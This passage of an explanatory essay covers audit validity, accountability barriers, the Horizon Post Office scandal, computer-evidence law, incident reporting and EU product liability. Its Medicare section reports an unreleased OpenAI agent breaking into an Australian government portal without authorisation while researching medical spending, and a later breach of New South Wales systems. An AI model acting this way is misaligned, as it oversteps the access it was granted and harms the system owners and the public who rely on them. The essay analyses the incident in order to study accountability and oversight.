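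Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and co-author of the paper, told NPR that widening an audit from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds more and more sources of variation to the result. A broad audit may therefore only support vaguer conclusions than a narrow one, at least until evaluators have better methods.

### When findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. A dated certificate doesn't solve this. CrowdStrike's sensor was certified, but it crashed because of a pattern file newer than the certificate.

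Under one proposal, audit certificates would state the conditions they depend on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would be downgraded automatically until someone reviewed the change. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year, and would look at new releases and serious incidents as they occur. Software would continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

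A program can easily compare the hash of the running model with the hash on the certificate every minute. Deciding which changes matter is harder, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed rule. If every edit to a model's instructions suspended the certificate, it would rarely be valid. But a small edit can make a product worse, as happened when Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its answers short.

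## Accountability when software or a learned system fails

Suppose an audit finds that a benefits office knew its letter-sorting system often missed eviction letters and used it anyway. The finding alone doesn't rehouse a tenant who lost their flat after the system missed their letter, or oblige anyone at the office to answer for the decision. Making someone answer for it requires accountability, a relationship in which an identified party must explain its conduct to another party that can judge it and impose consequences.

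People often confuse accountability with three related ideas:

- Causal responsibility means having helped to bring something about. The sorter's label helped to cause the loss of the flat, and so did the office's decision to have only a few staff read letters.
- Blame requires fault as well as causation. A manager who knew about the missed letters and still approved the sorter is to blame. A clerk who opened letters in the order the sorter gave them probably isn't.
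- Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a punishment. Under some laws, the office might have to compensate the tenant even if nobody there was at fault.

An office can meet its liability without explaining its conduct, for example if its insurer pays the tenant in a confidential settlement.

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens to divide accountability into four questions: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. In the tenant's case, the office might be accountable to an ombudsman for approving the sorter, whenever someone reports serious harm. If no ombudsman has the power to question the office, people may learn what happened from logs and audits without anyone having to answer for it.

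### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm. She described four barriers to accountability, and later co-wrote the 2022 paper that revises them for machine learning.

The first barrier is the problem of "many hands", in which many people contribute to one system. A program may contain the work of hundreds of people in several companies, and the person who made the harmful mistake may be far removed from whoever decided to use the program. Machine learning adds more people, because different teams may choose the task, collect the data, train the model and monitor it. Many teams also start from a model that someone else trained. For example, the letter scanner at the Department for Work and Pensions uses BART, a model developed by researchers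 at Facebook. If such a scanner fails, its owner can blame the original model, and the model's developers can reply that they never meant it for that job. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented. This excuse is more plausible for a learned model, because everyone expects it to make some errors. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector expected to be 94 percent accurate. If it misdiagnoses 60 of 1,000 patients, its developers can tell each of the 60 that the error was within the expected rate. But people decided that 94 percent was good enough, and they could often have chosen a different balance between missed cancers and false alarms.

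Another barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet for a shooting. With learned models, people can also blame the randomness of training, for example when a model misses a tumour. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", the title of the paper by Kroll and colleagues, because an algorithm can't have moral obligations.

The last barrier to accountability is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but use their terms of service to deny responsibility for what the products do. Some developers of learned systems also cite trade secrecy to refuse independent audits. Others blame their users, as Cooper and colleagues say has happened after accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot.

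### Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Horizon has no learned parts. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, were responsible for any money that Horizon showed as missing. Between 2000 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 of them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*.

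One of Horizon's faults became known as the Dalmellington bug, after a Scottish branch where it appeared in 2015. The screen froze while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of £8,000 in cash. Each time she pressed "enter", Horizon recorded the delivery again without showing it. It recorded four deliveries in total, or £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

English law made such errors very hard to challenge. Before 2000, anyone using a computer's records as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. It also cites the lawyer Paul Marshall, who traces the change to the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. The subpostmaster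 at Dalmellington could see that her screen had frozen, but not that Horizon was counting the same cash four times.

To rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed evidence of faults in Horizon. The Post Office had such evidence and did not disclose it to the people it was prosecuting. In 2019, after a group of subpostmasters sued, the courts finally established that Horizon was unreliable. Courts began overturning convictions soon afterwards, and in 2024 Parliament passed an act to quash most of the rest.

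Two of Nissenbaum's barriers fit this case badly. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was robust rather than excusing its bugs as inevitable, and it blamed the people who used the system rather than the computer, which is closer to the Autopilot example. Ownership without liability fits much better, because the Post Office controlled both the system and the evidence of its faults, while subpostmasters paid for the errors.

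Many people were involved, which may help to explain why it is taking so long to decide who was at fault. A police investigation was still under way in 2026. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. Its chief lawyer for part of that period declined to give oral evidence to the public inquiry, and the inquiry's chair had no adequate way to compel her because she lives abroad and isn't a British national. She now faces a disciplinary case over her failure to appear. The Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports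 complaints about slow progress in reviewing those cases.

### Whether courts should presume that computers work

In January 2025 the British government asked for views on changing the presumption. In October, Solicitors Journal wrote that it was still the law and called for urgent reform.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* says that cases involving thousands of digital documents could take much longer if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked correctly. One possibility is to treat text messages and social media posts differently from software-generated evidence, such as the shortfalls Horizon reported. The ministry also points out that changing the presumption that computers work correctly would not stop someone from misleading a court about a system's accuracy. But the system's owner would have to prove more from the start. A narrower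 reform could require the owner to hand over its list of known faults whenever a defendant disputes the system's figures.

A separate reform makes this question more pressing. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* reports that in July 2026 the government accepted proposals to let police use AI to sort and summarise evidence. The average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents, so officers need help. But if the software overlooks a document about a known fault, the defendant may never learn that the document exists.

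### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model and asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

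Documents that the government released in November show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email | 84 |
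| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | About 92 |

On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he told the committee no minister had heard from the company because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter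 and contacted technical people, and had been trying to work out a standard for what was then a voluntary disclosure.

The problem of many hands was minor here because one company had built the model, set the task and run the test. The government and OpenAI both used language that made the agent sound like the culprit. The government described it as "a rogue AI agent", and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". OpenAI still accepted that it had to answer for the breach. It had a forum to answer to, and it gave explanations that nobody outside the company could have supplied.

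The breach had few formal consequences. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the police had not opened a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Computer crime laws usually require that a person intended to get into a system and knew they had no permission, which is hard to establish when an agent chose the method. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

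### Reporting an incident

Australia plans to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require companies to report incidents quickly. In November 2026 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, but it did not publish the review. Some of the recommendations commit it to very little. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that quotes several of them, shows that under the one on mandatory reporting, the government only has to "consider" it. Another proposes options for making it a crime for companies not to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

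A deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach would have shortened only one part of the roughly 92-day delay, the 29 or more days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. Better monitoring might have shortened the period before the discovery, which lasted up to 54 days. The government was responsible for the last nine days.

Penalties can also discourage reporting. Suppose a company faces a fine of 10 million for a breach, and the chance that anyone else will discover it is 10 percent. Reporting the breach costs 10 million, while silence costs 1 million on average. The government would need an additional penalty of more than 90 million for concealment to make silence the worse choice, or it could reduce the fine for companies that report promptly. The Australian review suggests looking at legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses.

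California's existing reporting duty under SB 53 did not extend to the attack on Hugging Face. It covers stolen model weights or a loss of control that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody and doesn't seem to fit any of these categories. For incidents that do fit, developers normally have 15 days from discovery to tell the state. Under a similar deadline, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email.

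The voluntary White House accord is weaker still, because a company that breaks its pledge to work with an outside auditor does not break the law. If the company publicly and falsely claimed to have kept the pledge, American regulators might be able to pursue it for deceiving consumers, but that case would not compensate anyone harmed by the company's systems.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

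Victims of defective products have more legal protection in the European Union. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the new rules cover products put on the market after that date. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for harm caused by defects in that software.

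Liability under the directive is strict, which means that a victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The victim still has to prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. The directive makes the last two easier to prove:

- If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
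- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim can show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption with evidence. It can also escape liability in many cases by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

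Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product was faulty if the defendant withholds evidence. This is almost the opposite of the rule that the subpostmasters faced, when English courts presumed that Horizon worked although the Post Office had withheld the evidence against it. The English rule applies in criminal trials and the directive applies in claims for compensation, but the directive gives the party with the records a reason to produce them.

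The directive compensates individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy don't qualify on their own. Even in an EU country, someone in the subpostmasters' position could not use it to recover money they had paid to cover false shortfalls. The tenant's claim would probably fail too, unless losing the flat caused a recognised illness. The Australian government would have no claim, because it isn't an individual.

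### Whether strict liability removes the need to explain a failure

The main argument for strict liability is that victims of a complicated system usually can't find out who made which mistake. Cooper and colleagues recommend it for harms that many people contributed to. It would move the cost of bad luck from victims to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, and give that party a reason to take extraordinary care.

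Rules on evidence can affect a company's decision to test its software as much as the rule on fault does. Suppose a company's diagnostic software causes €100,000 of harm a year, and €30,000 of extra testing would halve it. If victims have to prove carelessness, and only one in five can, the company expects to pay €20,000 in compensation without the testing and none with it. If it cares only about money, it will skip the testing. Under strict liability it would pay for all the harm, so the testing would reduce compensation by €50,000 and be worth the cost. But if only one in five victims can show that the software caused their injury, the testing reduces compensation by just €10,000, and the company skips it again.

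It is harder to say what counts as a defect in a learned model. Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. When the 94 percent accurate cancer detector misses a tumour, the patient can argue that it failed. The manufacturer can reply that the detector worked as described and that doctors looking at the same pictures would be right only 90 percent of the time. To settle this, a court needs test results for both the detector and doctors on patients like this one. The patient doesn't have to explain which weights led to the wrong answer, but someone has to show how well the detector should have performed.

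A stricter rule could avoid this argument by making the developer pay for every harmful error, but it can penalise systems that do more good than harm. Suppose staff reach 50 of every 100 people with urgent messages in time, and a tool like the one at the Department for Work and Pensions raises this to 80. A developer that had to pay for the 20 missed messages, and got nothing for the 30 extra people reached, might not offer the tool at all. Software companies have long warned lawmakers that liability would stifle innovation. Cooper and colleagues cite this as an example of the industry's influence over regulation, but the warning may be partly right even if it serves the companies' interests.

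Strict liability also does little to deter harm that a company could never pay for. As the economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986, a company with assets of €10 million has no more to lose from a €1 billion disaster than from a €10 million one. Compulsory insurance helps if insurers can estimate the risk, which is difficult for failures that nobody has seen yet.

The case for strict liability is strongest when a product causes physical injury and has a clear manufacturer that can insure against the harm. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the customer may have chosen an unsuitable use and would have less reason to be careful if the developer paid for all the harm.

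### Accountability and safety

Accountability can give people someone to question, an explanation and a remedy, and it can give companies an incentive to do better. The subpostmasters eventually got their convictions quashed, though many waited more than a decade. Australia got its explanation within two weeks of making the breach public. The incentive also seems to have worked, at least for a time. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for similar incidents, and it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

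Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had begun to monitor models in real time during tests, with an alarm for any unintended contact with the internet. This had allowed the company to notify New South Wales of a breach of the state's systems within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for the Medicare portal. Monitoring and faster notification are not evidence that the agents are now safe, because they had still got into another government's systems.

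A lack of complaints is also weak evidence. Services Australia did not complain for 84 days because it didn't know that anyone had been inside the portal.
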